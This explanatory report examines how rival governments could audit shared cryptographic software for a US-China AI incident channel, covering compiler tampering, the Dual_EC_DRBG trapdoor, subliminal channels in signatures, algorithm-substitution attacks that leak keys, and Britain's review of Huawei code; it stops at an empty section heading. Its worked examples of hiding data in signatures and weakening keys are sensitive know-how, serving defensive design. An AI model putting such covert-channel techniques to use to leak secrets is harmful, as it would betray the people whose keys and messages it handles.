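# How rival governments could audit the same cryptographic software

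## What the two governments need to check

In a mutual audit of cryptographic software, two parties that distrust each other examine a program that both will rely on to protect secrets. Cryptographic software encrypts messages so that only the intended reader can understand them, attaches proof of who sent them and, in some designs, lets two parties compute an answer from data that neither shows the other. In an ordinary audit, auditors look mainly for mistakes. When the two parties are rival governments, auditors also have to look for a backdoor, a flaw inserted deliberately to gain hidden access or influence, and each government has an obvious reason to suspect the other of inserting one.

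The question became practical in September 2026, when the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. Software could carry warnings between the two governments without a human intermediary, or compare their incident records. Either job would involve information that a government would hate to see leaked, such as the fact that one of its laboratories has lost control of an AI system or that thieves have copied a model.

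China and the United States already routinely suspect each other's technology. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) gives examples from both sides. China's national vulnerability database reported what it described as a backdoor in Claude, the AI model of the American company Anthropic, and the Chinese firm Alibaba then banned internal use of Claude. The United States has restricted imports of advanced Chinese humanoid robots and connected power inverters on cybersecurity grounds.

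### Where the US-China channel stands

The two governments held their first official talks on AI on 14 May 2024. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the talks ended with no joint statement or common project. During President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, he and President Xi agreed to open a government-to-government dialogue. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a "protocol" for keeping powerful models away from non-state actors.

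The two sides then held the dialogue through their trade negotiators. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that the teams discussed AI in New York on 20 September. In a statement carried by Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, China's commerce ministry lists a first session of the AI dialogue among the results of that round, in which Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Bessent led the two teams.

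Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents and a further exchange by November. The announcement came on 25 September, at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington. Xinhua, China's state news agency, confirmed both points a day later in *Urgent* (2026). The American text uses "SI", for super intelligence, which is Trump's preferred term, while the Chinese text uses "AI" for the same subject. The two governments will need to agree more closely than this on a data format, down to every field.

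The channel was still unfinished in November. On 10 November, Bessent said the two countries were setting up a direct line so that either could promptly warn the other, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). The same day, Secretary of State Marco Rubio told reporters that technical-level conversations had taken place but there was nothing to announce, and called the matter "still a work in progress" (IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio*). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, where Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

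Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this. The two governments scheduled the next round of the dialogue for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* on the website of Taiwan's *United Daily News* (聯合新聞網).

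The public accounts don't specify the channel's technical form or some more basic matters. Before the Shenzhen meeting, the investor Stephen Wu named two of these matters in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*: whether the text defines an "incident" and who sits at each end of the channel.

### What the channel would carry, and how fast

*A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, by Karson and Koh of the policy research institute IAPS, offers provisional answers. It proposes that civilian agencies voluntarily exchange notices of factual, technical information, written to a shared template. The channel would exclude attribution, intelligence and wider disputes over AI governance. The paper defines an incident as a discrete event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and calls for an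 urgent, large-scale response. It also proposes regular non-emergency messages, so that the channel works when someone needs it.

Others would draw the boundary differently. Xiao would include notices of vulnerabilities in AI systems as well as accidents, and would start with named emergency contact points before building anything more elaborate. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology-policy analyst Paul Triolo suggests that an autonomous AI agent breaking into websites or other internet resources in either country would be a likely trigger. In the same article, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to concentrate on events that do grave damage to people or the economy, such as an AI system accidentally launching a cyberattack that knocks out a hospital. Triolo adds that the channel's durability would depend on how well the two sides protect sensitive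 information, which cryptography can help them do.

The proposals are clearer about what is too slow than about what would be fast enough. The existing military line, the Defense Telephone Link, needs 48 hours' notice to set up a call, and Karson and Koh argue that AI incidents may not leave that much time. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by 玉渊谭天, a Chinese commentary account linked to state media, lists what the November talks ought to settle: which events to report, how soon, what information to share, and what follows if a side fails to report. It proposes no deadline. The case for communicating within hours or minutes rests on scenarios like one from the researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times, in which AI agents get into the other country's sensitive infrastructure and one government has to assure the other that no deliberate attack is under way. That assurance is much less useful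 once the other side has begun to respond.

Even with good software, one government may not respond to the other. Karson and Koh recall that calls on the Beijing-Washington hotline went unanswered after the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and again after the 2001 air collision near Hainan. A government also cannot report incidents it does not know about. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, point out that no US federal law specifically requires AI companies to tell the government about safety incidents, and that in China several agencies share oversight of them.

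The smallest useful template has four fields: whether there is a serious incident, its category, its time, and whether help is wanted. The first field takes one bit and separates a real notice from a drill. The second takes three bits and could list the five shared risks that Karson and Koh name, which are misuse by non-state actors, malfunction, loss of control, theft by third parties and unintended cross-border effects. A time stamp accurate to the minute needs 20 bits, because a year has 525,600 minutes. The request for help takes one bit.

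The notice is therefore 25 bits long. Computers store data in bytes of eight bits, so it occupies four bytes, with seven bits left over. Seven bits are enough to encode one letter of English text, so a dishonest program could use them to leak a document one character per notice. The two governments would have to agree that the spare bits are always zero and that the receiving program rejects any notice in which they are not.

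### From source code to running machine

A program begins as source code, text in a programming language that a trained person can read and argue about. A processor cannot run that text, so a program called a compiler translates it into a binary, the machine instructions that the processor runs. The toolchain is the compiler and all the other programs that help build the binary. People can study a binary directly, but the work is slow, and the binary usually lacks the names and comments that explain the source code. An auditor who has approved only the source code has therefore not checked the instructions that the machine will run.

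A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, commonly 256 bits long and usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, and in practice two different files do not share one. Officials in Washington and Beijing can therefore check whether they hold identical files by reading the 64 characters to each other over the telephone. A match does not show that the file is harmless, because both sides could hold the same sabotaged program.

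The specification is the exact statement of what the software should do. Auditors check the software against it, and without one they can only look for things that seem odd. For the four-field notice, the specification would define the position of every bit, the encryption method, the response to a malformed message, and what the program must never do, such as open any other file on the machine.

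The trusted base is everything that must be correct and honest for the security claim to hold. For the notice program, it includes the compiler, the operating system, the processor, the component that supplies random numbers, and the people with access to the machine. A component belongs to the trusted base if its failure would break the claim, whether or not anybody has good reason to trust it. Auditors can examine the trusted base and make it smaller, but they cannot eliminate it.

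### The chain of claims

Before a government relies on the program, its auditors have to accept five claims:

1. The specification is safe: a program that follows it exactly gives nobody access or influence beyond what the two governments have agreed.
2. The source code meets the specification and does nothing else.
3. The binary comes from that source code.
4. The machine runs that binary, and nothing else on the machine interferes with it or reads its secrets.
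5. Later changes keep the first four claims true.

Each claim holds only if the others do, and one line of the program illustrates why. Each notice carries a digital signature, a number that the sender's program computes from the notice and a secret signing key. The receiver checks the signature using a matching public key that the sender provided in advance. When Washington first sets up its program, one line of source code gets 256 random bits from the machine to make the signing key. Somebody in Beijing trying to guess that key would face 2^256 possibilities, roughly a 1 followed by 77 zeros, and would never finish.

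Suppose the specification is sound and experts from both countries have read that line and found it correct, but somebody has tampered with the compiler. For that line, the altered compiler produces instructions that draw only 32 random bits and stretch them to 256 by a fixed formula. The key looks as random as before, but there are only 2^32 possible keys, about 4.3 billion, and anyone who knows the formula can generate each one and check it against Washington's public key. At a million keys a second, the search takes at most 72 minutes. That person can then send Beijing, or publish, a notice reading "serious incident, loss of control, help wanted" with a valid American signature.

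Only the third claim is false in this story. The auditors' source code has no flaws. The machine runs the binary it received, and the two governments' hashes match because both computed them from the same bad file. The weakness could have come in at any other link with the same result: a specification that permits short keys, a mistake in the source code that overwrites most of the key, a random-number chip with predictable output, or a repair two years later that changes the wrong line. An attacker needs only one weak link, so the auditors have to check all five.

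### Three arrangements

Who writes the program and where it runs determine how much of this a government must check on the other side. With *separate implementations*, each government writes its own program from one agreed specification and runs it. With *shared code*, both run the same audited program, each on its own machine. With a *shared machine*, one computer holds both governments' secrets, and both must trust it.

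| Claim | Separate implementations | Shared code | Shared machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification is safe | Both check one text | Both check one text | Both check one text |
| Source meets specification | Each checks only its own | Both check the same source | Both check the same source |
| Binary comes from source | Each checks only its own | Both check a common binary, or each builds its own | Both check the one binary |
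| Machine runs that binary | Each checks only its own | Each checks only its own | Both check the one machine |
| Later changes are safe | Both check changes to the specification | Both check every change to specification or code | Both check every change, including to hardware |

The first column looks the most comfortable for rivals because neither government has to read or run the other's code. But each has to fund a whole program, and the two teams may interpret the specification differently and not find out until an emergency. Each side also remains exposed to the other's mistakes. If Beijing's program generated weak signing keys, a third party could forge Chinese notices to Washington, and Washington would not find the fault by auditing its own code.

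Shared code lets experts from both countries examine the same program, so both benefit when either finds a flaw. It also exposes both countries to any flaw that everyone missed. Each government must check who wrote each part.

Neither government can see into the other's machine room, so neither can know that the other is running the program it claims to run. Both arrangements therefore depend on a protocol (the agreed sequence of messages and the rules for handling them) that protects each side even if the other runs an altered program, and the specification should state this requirement. If the protocol is safe only when both sides run the agreed program, each government has to verify the other's binary and hardware, and they lose most of the advantage of keeping separate machines.

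The two governments don't need a shared machine to send a four-field notice, because no computer has to hold both sides' secrets to pass 25 bits from one capital to the other. A shared machine becomes tempting when they want to compare secrets, for example when each holds a confidential list of incidents and wants to learn only which entries appear on both. A single trusted computer could do that with a very simple program, but both governments would have to agree on who builds it, who guards it and who may open it. Cryptographic protocols can make some of these comparisons between two separate machines, so that each government keeps its own list. Their specifications are far more complicated, though, which makes a hidden weakness harder to spot.

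## Agreeing on a protocol with no hidden weakness or hidden channel

A program can follow its specification exactly and still be insecure, because whoever drafted the specification may have planted a weakness in it. Auditors cannot find such a weakness by comparing the source code with the specification, or by checking the binary and the machine. The weakness may be in the algorithm, if its designer knows a mathematical shortcut that nobody else knows. It may also be in the message format, if the format lets a program choose some values freely and so leak information in messages that look normal.

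### Algorithms from a rival's agency

The NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, designed a random-number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG. According to Ashur and Luykx's *An Account of the ISO/IEC Standardization of Simon and Speck*, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) adopted it in November 2005, before the American standards agency NIST did.

The generator works with points on an elliptic curve, a mathematical structure in which adding a point Q to itself s times gives another point, sQ. A computer finds sQ from s and Q almost instantly, but nobody knows a practical way to get back from sQ to s. The standard fixes two points, P and Q, and the generator keeps a secret number s. In each round it takes two steps:

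1. It computes sQ and outputs the point's x-coordinate, minus 16 bits, as its random number.
2. It computes sP and keeps that point's x-coordinate as its next secret number.

Suppose whoever chose the points picked a secret number d and set P = dQ. After seeing one output, that person can try all 65,536 possibilities for the missing 16 bits, one of which gives the point sQ. Multiplying that point by d gives d × sQ = s × dQ = sP, which contains the generator's next secret number. If Washington's notice program sent one output openly, say as a random value at the start of a message, and made its signing key from the next output, the holder of d could calculate the key.

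Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed out this possibility in 2007. They could not show that anybody knew d, and the two points alone can't settle the question, because some d exists for every such pair. In 2013, press reports based on Edward Snowden's documents linked the standard to an NSA programme for weakening encryption, and NIST then advised against using the generator. Ashur and Luykx call it "backdoored" without qualification, but the mathematics proves only that a trapdoor was possible, and the NSA has never shown publicly how it chose the points.

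An intruder can also take over a trapdoor by replacing the value it depends on. The American company Juniper Networks used the generator in its firewalls with its own value of Q. In 2015 it disclosed unauthorised changes to its code, and outside researchers found that somebody had replaced Q, a change that would have let the intruder decrypt customers' traffic.

Soon after the Dual_EC_DRBG controversy, the NSA proposed two of its own ciphers (methods of encryption), Simon and Speck, for another ISO standard. It had published them in 2013 for small devices with little computing power. ISO delegates rejected both in April 2018, after more than three years of deliberation. Tech Monitor reports that delegates feared a backdoor, and that some claimed the NSA would not answer questions about the matrices (grids of constants) in the part of Simon that expands the key. Tomer Ashur, who represented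 Belgium, said that an agency that could not explain its decisions could not expect trust. The NSA replied that its own analysts had studied the ciphers for years and that academics had done so since 2014.

Nobody has published a backdoor in Simon or Speck. NSA's *SIMON and SPECK New Publication Update* records that ISO published standards in November 2018 for using both ciphers in radio-frequency identification tags, after refusing them for another purpose. The ISO/IEC catalogue lists the Simon standard as confirmed in April 2024. China or the United States could likewise refuse the other's proposal for the incident channel without its experts finding a flaw.

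An agency's willingness to use its own algorithm does little to reassure a rival. The cryptographer Bernstein (2025), a persistent critic of the NSA, objected to a proposal for TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic, and asked whether an attacker could buy the standardisation of weakened cryptography. According to Bernstein, the proposal's supporters mainly argued that the NSA was buying the same cryptography for itself. This is one side's account of an ongoing dispute, but the argument would fail against a trapdoor like Dual_EC's, because the algorithm stays safe for whoever holds the secret value d.

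### Choosing an algorithm that neither side rigged

The easiest option is to use an algorithm that neither government designed and that many hostile experts have tried to break. NIST found one through an open competition for the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). It called for entries in 1997, accepted fifteen candidates, narrowed them to five, and in 2000 chose a design by two Belgians, Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen. Entrants had to explain their designs publicly, and rival teams had an incentive to break them. The United States later approved AES for its own top-secret information.

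The contest took about four years, which is too long for two governments that want a channel soon, but they can use its result without repeating it. That result comes with a record of failed attacks that has kept growing in the twenty-five years since NIST published the standard. A machine-checked proof of the protocol, covered in a later section, would not replace that record, because such proofs normally assume that the underlying algorithms are sound.

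Most algorithms also contain constants, which can attract suspicion for decades if they are unexplained. DES, the American cipher that AES replaced, used substitution tables whose design criteria its makers kept secret. In the 2005 Black Hat talk *Building Robust Backdoors in Secret Symmetric Ciphers*, Young repeats cryptographer Alan Konheim's recollection that the tables went to Washington and came back different. In 1994 Don Coppersmith, one of the IBM designers, revealed that the tables had been built to resist an attack that was not yet publicly known in the 1970s. Outsiders had no way of knowing this while the criteria were secret.

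Young gives the usual remedy, which is to derive constants from a universal number such as π or e, or from a hash whose input the designer publishes. This leaves some room for cheating, because the designer still chooses which number to use, where in its digits to start, which hash function to apply and how to encode the result. Twenty yes-or-no choices of this kind give 2^20, or about a million, constants that look legitimate, and the designer could try them all and keep one with a rare weakness.

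The governments can prevent this by fixing the derivation rule first and then feeding it a random number from each side. Each side sends a hash of its number and reveals the number only after receiving the other's hash. The hash acts as a commitment because the sender can't change the number afterwards, and the other side can't work out a long random number from its hash. Neither side can therefore choose its number to suit the other's. If one side refuses to reveal its number, both can see who stopped.

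### One-time tapes and combined pads

When Washington and Moscow agreed to set up their hotline in June 1963, they avoided choosing a cipher by using one-time tapes, reels of random characters that both ends held, used once and then destroyed. Bellovin (2025), in *New White Paper*, a message to a cryptography mailing list, explains that neither government would have wanted to disclose its own top-secret ciphers or its procedures for handling keys, and that everyone already understood one-time pads. Under the agreement, each government made the tapes for its own outgoing messages and delivered them through its embassy in the other's capital.

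A one-time pad is a string of random bits as long as the message. The sender combines the message and the pad with XOR, which gives 0 when two bits are equal and 1 when they differ. The receiver applies XOR with the same pad to get the message back. However far mathematics and computing advance, anyone without the pad can learn only the message's length, because every message of that length would fit the encrypted text equally well.

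One-time pads are hard to use because governments must make enough random bits, deliver them, store them safely and destroy them after use. Bellovin links failures at these tasks to several historic codebreaking successes, including Venona, the American effort that read Soviet messages. He also argues that pads are useful even to governments that could deliver the messages themselves by the same secure route, because they can exchange pads in calm periods, whereas a crisis may leave no time for a courier. CATALINK, a proposed crisis-communication network described later, also relies on physical key exchange.

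Both sides still have to trust the randomness of the pads. If Washington makes pad A and Beijing makes pad B, they can encrypt with A XOR B, and it is enough for one of the two pads to be good. Take a single bit, and suppose that Washington's faulty generator produces a 1 nine times out of ten while Beijing's produces a 1 half the time. The combined bit is 1 when the two differ:

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.5

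Replacing 0.9 with any other value gives the same result. For a whole pad of n bits, if A is fixed at any value, even all zeros, each of the 2^n possible values of B gives a different combined pad. All values of B are equally likely, so all the combined pads are too.

The argument fails if B depends on A. If Beijing saw Washington's pad first and returned a copy, the combined pad would be all zeros and the message would be sent unencrypted. More subtly, Beijing could return A XOR C, where C is a string it has given to a third party, and the combined pad would then be C. The commitments described above prevent both tricks because each side sends a hash of its pad before either reveals the pad itself. They cannot stop a government from leaking pads or messages that it legitimately holds.

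The same method works for ciphers. China has a national cipher, SM4, and may not want to rely on AES alone. Each cipher can stretch a short key into a long string of random-looking bits, and the program can XOR the two strings before encrypting. If the keys are independent, an outsider would have to break both ciphers to read a message. However, auditors would have to check a second algorithm, which can have its own programming mistakes.

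### Simmons and the missile silos

A program that encrypts messages can hide information in them for a reader its owner never intended, even if it uses a one-time pad or a good cipher. *The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998) recounts that in 1978 the United States was considering a protocol that would let the Soviet Union verify how many Minuteman missiles stood in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. The Soviet Union needed signed messages that it could check and that the United States could not forge. Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at the American weapons laboratory Sandia, discovered that the signatures could be used as a subliminal channel, a way to send a second message that nobody could detect.

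*The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons 1985) uses a general treaty-monitoring system to show how a hidden channel can work. A sensor encrypts its report with a secret key. The host country, where the sensor stands, has a decryption key and uses it to confirm that the report contains only what the treaty allows. But suppose there are secretly two encryption keys, and messages encrypted with either one decrypt to the same report. The sensor can then use one key to send a hidden 0 and the other to send a hidden 1. The host sees the expected report either way. The receiver encrypts the report again with both keys and learns the hidden bit by checking which result matches the sensor's message.

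In the silo protocol, ten such bits would have been enough to identify any silo in a field of 1,000, because ten bits distinguish 2^10 = 1,024 cases. A Soviet device that was supposed to report only "missile" or "no missile" could also have transmitted its location, and a series of such reports would have given Moscow a target list.

Accounts differ on the mathematics of the original attack. The bibliography by Anderson and Petitcolas in *Information Hiding* (1999) summarises Simmons's own history of the episode. In that version, the sensors applied a Soviet algorithm and then an American one, and the danger was that the Soviet side might choose Rabin encryption, in which one report can have two encrypted forms. *The Newton Channel* (1996), by Anderson, Vaudenay and colleagues, instead mentions an early scheme based on discrete logarithms, a different kind of problem. The cryptography writer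 Klaus Schmeh says on ScienceBlogs (2018) that he could not work out the attack from Simmons's chapter. One of his readers doubts the blog's claim that the SALT II treaty cut the number of Minuteman missiles.

The Rabin version is better supported because it comes from a summary of Simmons's own account and matches the pairs of encrypted messages in his 1985 paper. The uncertainty doesn't affect the principle, which Simmons worked out in full.

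In Simmons's first design, hiding a bit weakened the protection against forgery. Suppose a report has 48 bits and the sensor adds 16 zeros, which the receiver expects to find after decryption. A forger who sends a random 64-bit string has one chance in 2^16, or 65,536, of producing those zeros. If every report has two valid encrypted forms, so that the choice between them can carry a hidden bit, the forger's chance doubles to one in 32,768, a loss of one bit of protection. The digital signatures that Simmons examined next had more room for hidden data. One third of each transmission was the message, one third protected against forgery, and the last third could carry something else.

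### How many bits a signature can hide

Taher ElGamal's signature scheme, one of those that Simmons studied, shows where the free space comes from. A prime number p and a number g are public, and the signer has a secret signing key x. To sign a message M, the signer picks a fresh random number k and calculates two numbers, r and s:

- r = g^k mod p
- s is the solution of k × s = M − x × r (mod p − 1)

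Here "mod" means the remainder after division. The pair (r, s) is the signature. Anyone can check it with the signer's public key, but the check does not show whether k was random.

If the signer has given x to an accomplice, k can be the hidden message. Take p = 23, g = 5 and x = 6, with M = 9 as the open message and k = 7 as the hidden one. Then r = 5^7 mod 23 = 17, and s = 15. The accomplice knows every value in the second equation except k, so they can solve 15k = 17 (mod 22) to get k = 7. Real schemes use numbers hundreds of digits long, so a single signature can carry a long hidden message. But the accomplice can also use x to forge the signer's signatures.

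Anderson and colleagues explain that a program can also hide information without giving away the signing key. It tries different values of k until the last ten bits of r match the ten bits to be sent. Each try has a 1 in 1,024 chance of success, so the search takes about a thousand tries on average. In general, hiding n bits takes about 2^n tries, so each additional bit doubles the work. A machine that makes a million tries a second needs about a second for 20 bits, 18 minutes for 30 and nearly 13 days for 40.

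At ten bits per message, a program could leak a 256-bit signing key in 26 messages. Karson and Koh's otherwise sensible proposal for regular non-emergency messages would provide that many in under four weeks at one a day. Nobody could see the leak happening, because the program can encrypt the hidden bits with a key that only the accomplice knows, so they look as random as the bits they replace.

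The choice of numbers in the specification also affects how much a signer can hide. Anderson and colleagues found that ElGamal's scheme has an additional large channel when p − 1 has many small factors, because outsiders can then calculate part of k. The American Digital Signature Algorithm (DSA) closes this channel by working in a group with a prime number of elements. Simmons had called DSA the most hospitable setting for hidden messages yet discovered, while Anderson and colleagues concluded that its design minimises them. Both of the older methods still work in DSA, though, because the signer chooses k.

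### Sabotaged programs that behave normally

*Security of Symmetric Encryption against Mass Surveillance* (Mihir Bellare, Kenneth Paterson and Phillip Rogaway, 2014) describes how an attacker could exploit this freedom in encryption software. In an algorithm-substitution attack, somebody replaces the user's encryption program with one whose messages decrypt correctly and look normal, but leak the user's key to the attacker. For each message, one version of the attack tries random values until a secret test on the encrypted message gives the next bit of the key. This takes two tries per message on average, and 256 messages leak a 256-bit key.

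Sabotage of the incident channel would most likely harm the government that owns the sabotaged machine. Washington, for example, could run an altered program in good faith and send Beijing correct notices, and whoever had altered the program could read Washington's secrets from those notices. An audit of the source code and binary may catch the alteration. There are also three main ways to design the protocol so that the attacker gains little even if the audit misses it.

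Bellare, Paterson and Rogaway proved that a program can't leak secrets through its choice of encrypted text if only one text will decrypt correctly for any given key, message and message number. The program has to send that text or one that the receiver will reject. Both sides must therefore keep count of the messages. If the sender loses count and reuses a number, with many ciphers the two messages sent under that number will reveal information about each other. The proof also assumes that a sabotaged program's messages always decrypt. Jean Paul Degabriele, Pooya Farshim and Bertram Poettering objected to this assumption in 2015, because a sabotaged program could behave perfectly until it received a particular trigger.

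For signatures, a *deterministic* scheme is weaker than a *unique* one. The popular scheme Ed25519 is deterministic because it derives the value corresponding to k from the key and the message. But a sabotaged program can use a different value, and the signature will still pass the check. Only somebody with the signing key can detect this, for example by running a second machine and comparing signatures. In a unique scheme, such as a suitable form of RSA, each message has just one valid signature, so the receiver can reject anything else. However, RSA signatures are long, commonly 384 bytes for a four-byte notice, and a large quantum computer could forge them. The main post-quantum signature standard, ML-DSA, has a deterministic mode but does not give unique signatures.

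If a signature scheme needs a random number k, the receiver can help choose it. The signer picks k1 and sends a commitment to g^k1. The receiver replies with a random k2, and the signer uses k = k1 + k2. Once the signer opens the commitment, the receiver can check that r equals g^k1 × g^k2 without learning k. Because the signer had to fix k1 before seeing k2, it can't search for an r that carries hidden data.

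This requires the two sides to exchange messages before every signature, which is awkward in an emergency, although they could prepare a stock of values in advance. It also leaves a small gap because a participant who dislikes the outcome can always refuse to continue, as several papers in Anderson and Petitcolas's bibliography point out. A program that can abort and restart without limit can search as before, but the other side now sees every attempt. Hiding ten bits would take about a thousand abandoned attempts, and the receiver would notice long before then.

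*Cryptographic Reverse Firewalls* (Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz, 2015) proposes placing a second machine between the user's computer and the outside world. This reverse firewall protects the user from their own computer by replacing the random part of each outgoing message with fresh randomness. In ElGamal encryption, for example, a message m becomes the pair (g^k, m × y^k), where y is the receiver's public key and k is a random number the computer picks. The firewall picks its own random t and multiplies the two parts by g^t and y^t. The result, (g^(k+t), m × y^(k+t)), still decrypts to m but no longer reveals anything the computer hid in k.

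The firewall holds no secret keys. If the computer follows the protocol correctly, a malicious firewall can do no more harm to secrecy than any eavesdropper, although it can block messages. Each government could therefore build its own firewall and put it in front of the shared program, without asking the other to trust it. The defence fails if the same attacker controls both the computer and the firewall. It also requires schemes that let an outsider alter an encrypted message without corrupting it, which designers usually try to prevent. If the computer signs the encrypted message, for instance, the firewall's change will invalidate an ordinary signature.

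### A notice with nothing left to choose

The four-field notice is so small that it needs very little randomness. The category field has eight possible values, but only five stand for a category. The receiver should reject any notice that uses one of the other three, as well as any notice whose spare bits are not zero.

Four bytes of a combined one-time pad can encrypt the notice, so the governments need not agree on a cipher. But Jon Callas, to whom Bellovin was replying, pointed out that one-time pads are malleable, meaning that flipping a bit of the encrypted message flips the same bit of the notice. An intruder on the line could make a real incident look like a drill by flipping the first bit, without being able to read the notice. The notice therefore needs an authentication tag, a short check value that the sender calculates from the notice and a secret one-time key. A well-known method,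 Poly1305, uses 32 bytes of key to make a 16-byte tag, and each notice has exactly one correct tag under a given key.

Every message is then 20 bytes long, and the agreed pad, key and notice determine every bit. A government that suspects its own machine can have a second team build another machine, give both machines the same input, and hold back the message if the outputs differ. The comparison might delay a real warning, so officials would need to set a rule for that case in advance. Each notice uses 36 bytes of secret material, so hourly messages for a year would use 8,760 × 36 = 315,360 bytes in each direction, which fits easily on any memory card now on sale.

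Unlike signatures, shared keys don't let either government prove to a third party that the other wrote a particular notice, because both can calculate a valid tag. Rivals exchanging confidential warnings may not mind. If they do want proof, they can use a unique signature or the design in Simmons's 1988 paper *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*. The design chains together authentication systems from the different parties so that each needs to trust only the part it contributed, and an outside arbiter can still be convinced. It addresses forged data, though, and would need a separate check for hidden channels.

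The pads could become a much larger hidden channel than the notices. Washington would give Beijing hundreds of kilobytes of supposedly random bits, and a sabotaged generator could hide encrypted secrets in them. Combining the pads with XOR doesn't help, because Beijing receives pad A directly. Washington can prevent this leak by making the pads on a machine that has never held secrets and isn't connected to any machine that holds them.

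The program can also hide information in when it sends a message. If it can send an hourly drill at any second of the hour, it has 3,600 choices, enough to hide 11 bits. A separate device that releases each drill exactly on the hour removes most of this freedom. The protocol should also fix the contents of drills, since a program free to fill in the time field could hide 20 bits there. A program could still skip a drill, and each skip could carry one hidden bit, so the receiving side should report each missing drill and the sender should investigate it.

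## Reading the source code: how review is arranged and what it finds

Once the two governments have agreed on a sound specification, their auditors must check that the source code meets it and does nothing else. The obvious way is for people to read the code. The fullest public record of people doing this across a political divide comes from the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire, which opened in November 2010 to examine the Chinese company's telecoms equipment for Britain.

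Through HCSEC, Britain audited a foreign company, whereas Washington and Beijing would be auditing each other. Britain showed Huawei none of its own code, and Huawei had reason to cooperate because it wanted to keep selling to British phone networks. The record is still useful because it shows how a suspicious government got access to code from a rival country, how much of the code its reviewers covered, and how confident the government was afterwards.

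### Who read Huawei's code

Huawei employed the reviewers. In June 2013, Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee recommended that GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, employ them instead. Kim Darroch, the National Security Adviser, rejected this in the UK Government's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013). Huawei had non-disclosure agreements with hundreds of suppliers, which would have complicated access for reviewers from outside the company. Darroch also worried that taxpayers could face commercial risks if GCHQ stood between Huawei and its British customers. He accepted that the arrangement appeared to create conflicts of interest, but thought it was the best way to keep complete access to Huawei's products, code and engineers.

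GCHQ controlled hiring by leading the appointment of senior staff and, through its National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), sponsoring everyone's security clearance. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021), staff needed the same level of vetting as members of the intelligence services. Vetting typically took six months, and recruits worked under escort until it was complete. One recruit failed after starting work and had to leave, according to the Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* (2019).

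From 2014, an Oversight Board supervised the centre. The head of the NCSC chaired it, a senior Huawei executive was deputy chair, and the other members included officials and representatives of the phone companies. The board worked by consensus, but GCHQ had the final say when members disagreed. Two governments of equal standing could not give either side the final say, so they would need a different rule, such as letting either government block a version of the program until its own auditors are satisfied.

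The NCSC, the phone companies and HCSEC together set priorities for which products to examine, and an NCSC technical director approved the annual programme. In its 2021 report, the HCSEC Oversight Board complained that a contractual matter had limited the NCSC's choice in practice, and insisted that the NCSC must be free to choose alone. A supplier that can influence the choice can steer reviewers away from its worst code. For a small incident program, the two governments can avoid this problem by having both teams read all the code.

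The accountancy firm Ernst & Young checked each year whether HCSEC was independent of Huawei's headquarters. Its vetted auditors looked at budgets, recruitment, purchasing, planning, reporting and Huawei's cooperation. They did not assess the quality of the technical work or test who could get into the building or its computers. In 2020 they found that Huawei had delivered six of nine hardware requests late, and that it had allowed the letter giving HCSEC's managing director authority over money and staff to lapse in December.

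More worryingly, the previous year's audit found that three reports had reached Huawei before HCSEC formally disclosed them to the NCSC or the phone companies, according to *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020* (2020). All three concerned low-impact issues, and HCSEC changed its reporting system to prevent a repeat. In a mutual audit, a similar leak could warn whoever had planted a backdoor that reviewers were close to finding it.

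When HCSEC moved in 2018, British security officials confirmed that the new premises were secure enough for its work, and Huawei's headquarters separately approved them for storing its source code. The incident program wouldn't need these approvals, because it has no commercial secrets to protect and its security should depend on secret keys rather than secret code. Each government could keep a full copy of the code and study it in its own country. The governments could even publish the code and let outsiders look for flaws.

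### Thirty reports in a year

HCSEC was slow to become fully operational. In 2013 the parliamentary committee asked why it was only then approaching full functionality, more than seven years after BT had awarded Huawei a contract. The UK Government (2013) replied that the centre had not existed until 2010. Even so, the centre had taken almost three years from its opening to get that far.

In 2020 the centre had 39 staff and produced 30 reports: 24 on individual products, five on whole deployments in phone networks, and one on software quality. The pandemic slowed it down because reviewers could do the core work only inside the secure building. In 2018, a more normal year, 38 staff completed 39 product evaluations and three deployment evaluations. That is about one evaluation per employee, although staff also built tools, checked repairs and moved offices.

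These figures are a poor guide to how long it would take to review a short program, because Huawei's products were enormous. In its 2020 report, the HCSEC Oversight Board acknowledged that the analysts could not examine the equipment effectively without tools to scan all of it. In 2019, HCSEC also had to analyse a different body of code for each of Britain's four mobile operators, which used five versions of the same 5G base station.

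For years, the reviewers did not have all the code. HCSEC first tried to match source code to a binary in 2011 and failed because a Huawei team had been sending only the parts needed for features that British operators had bought. The difficulty of matching source to binary, which the next section covers, revealed this gap. Huawei promised full code in December 2016 and appears to have supplied it since 2017.

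### From "sufficiently mitigated" to "limited assurance"

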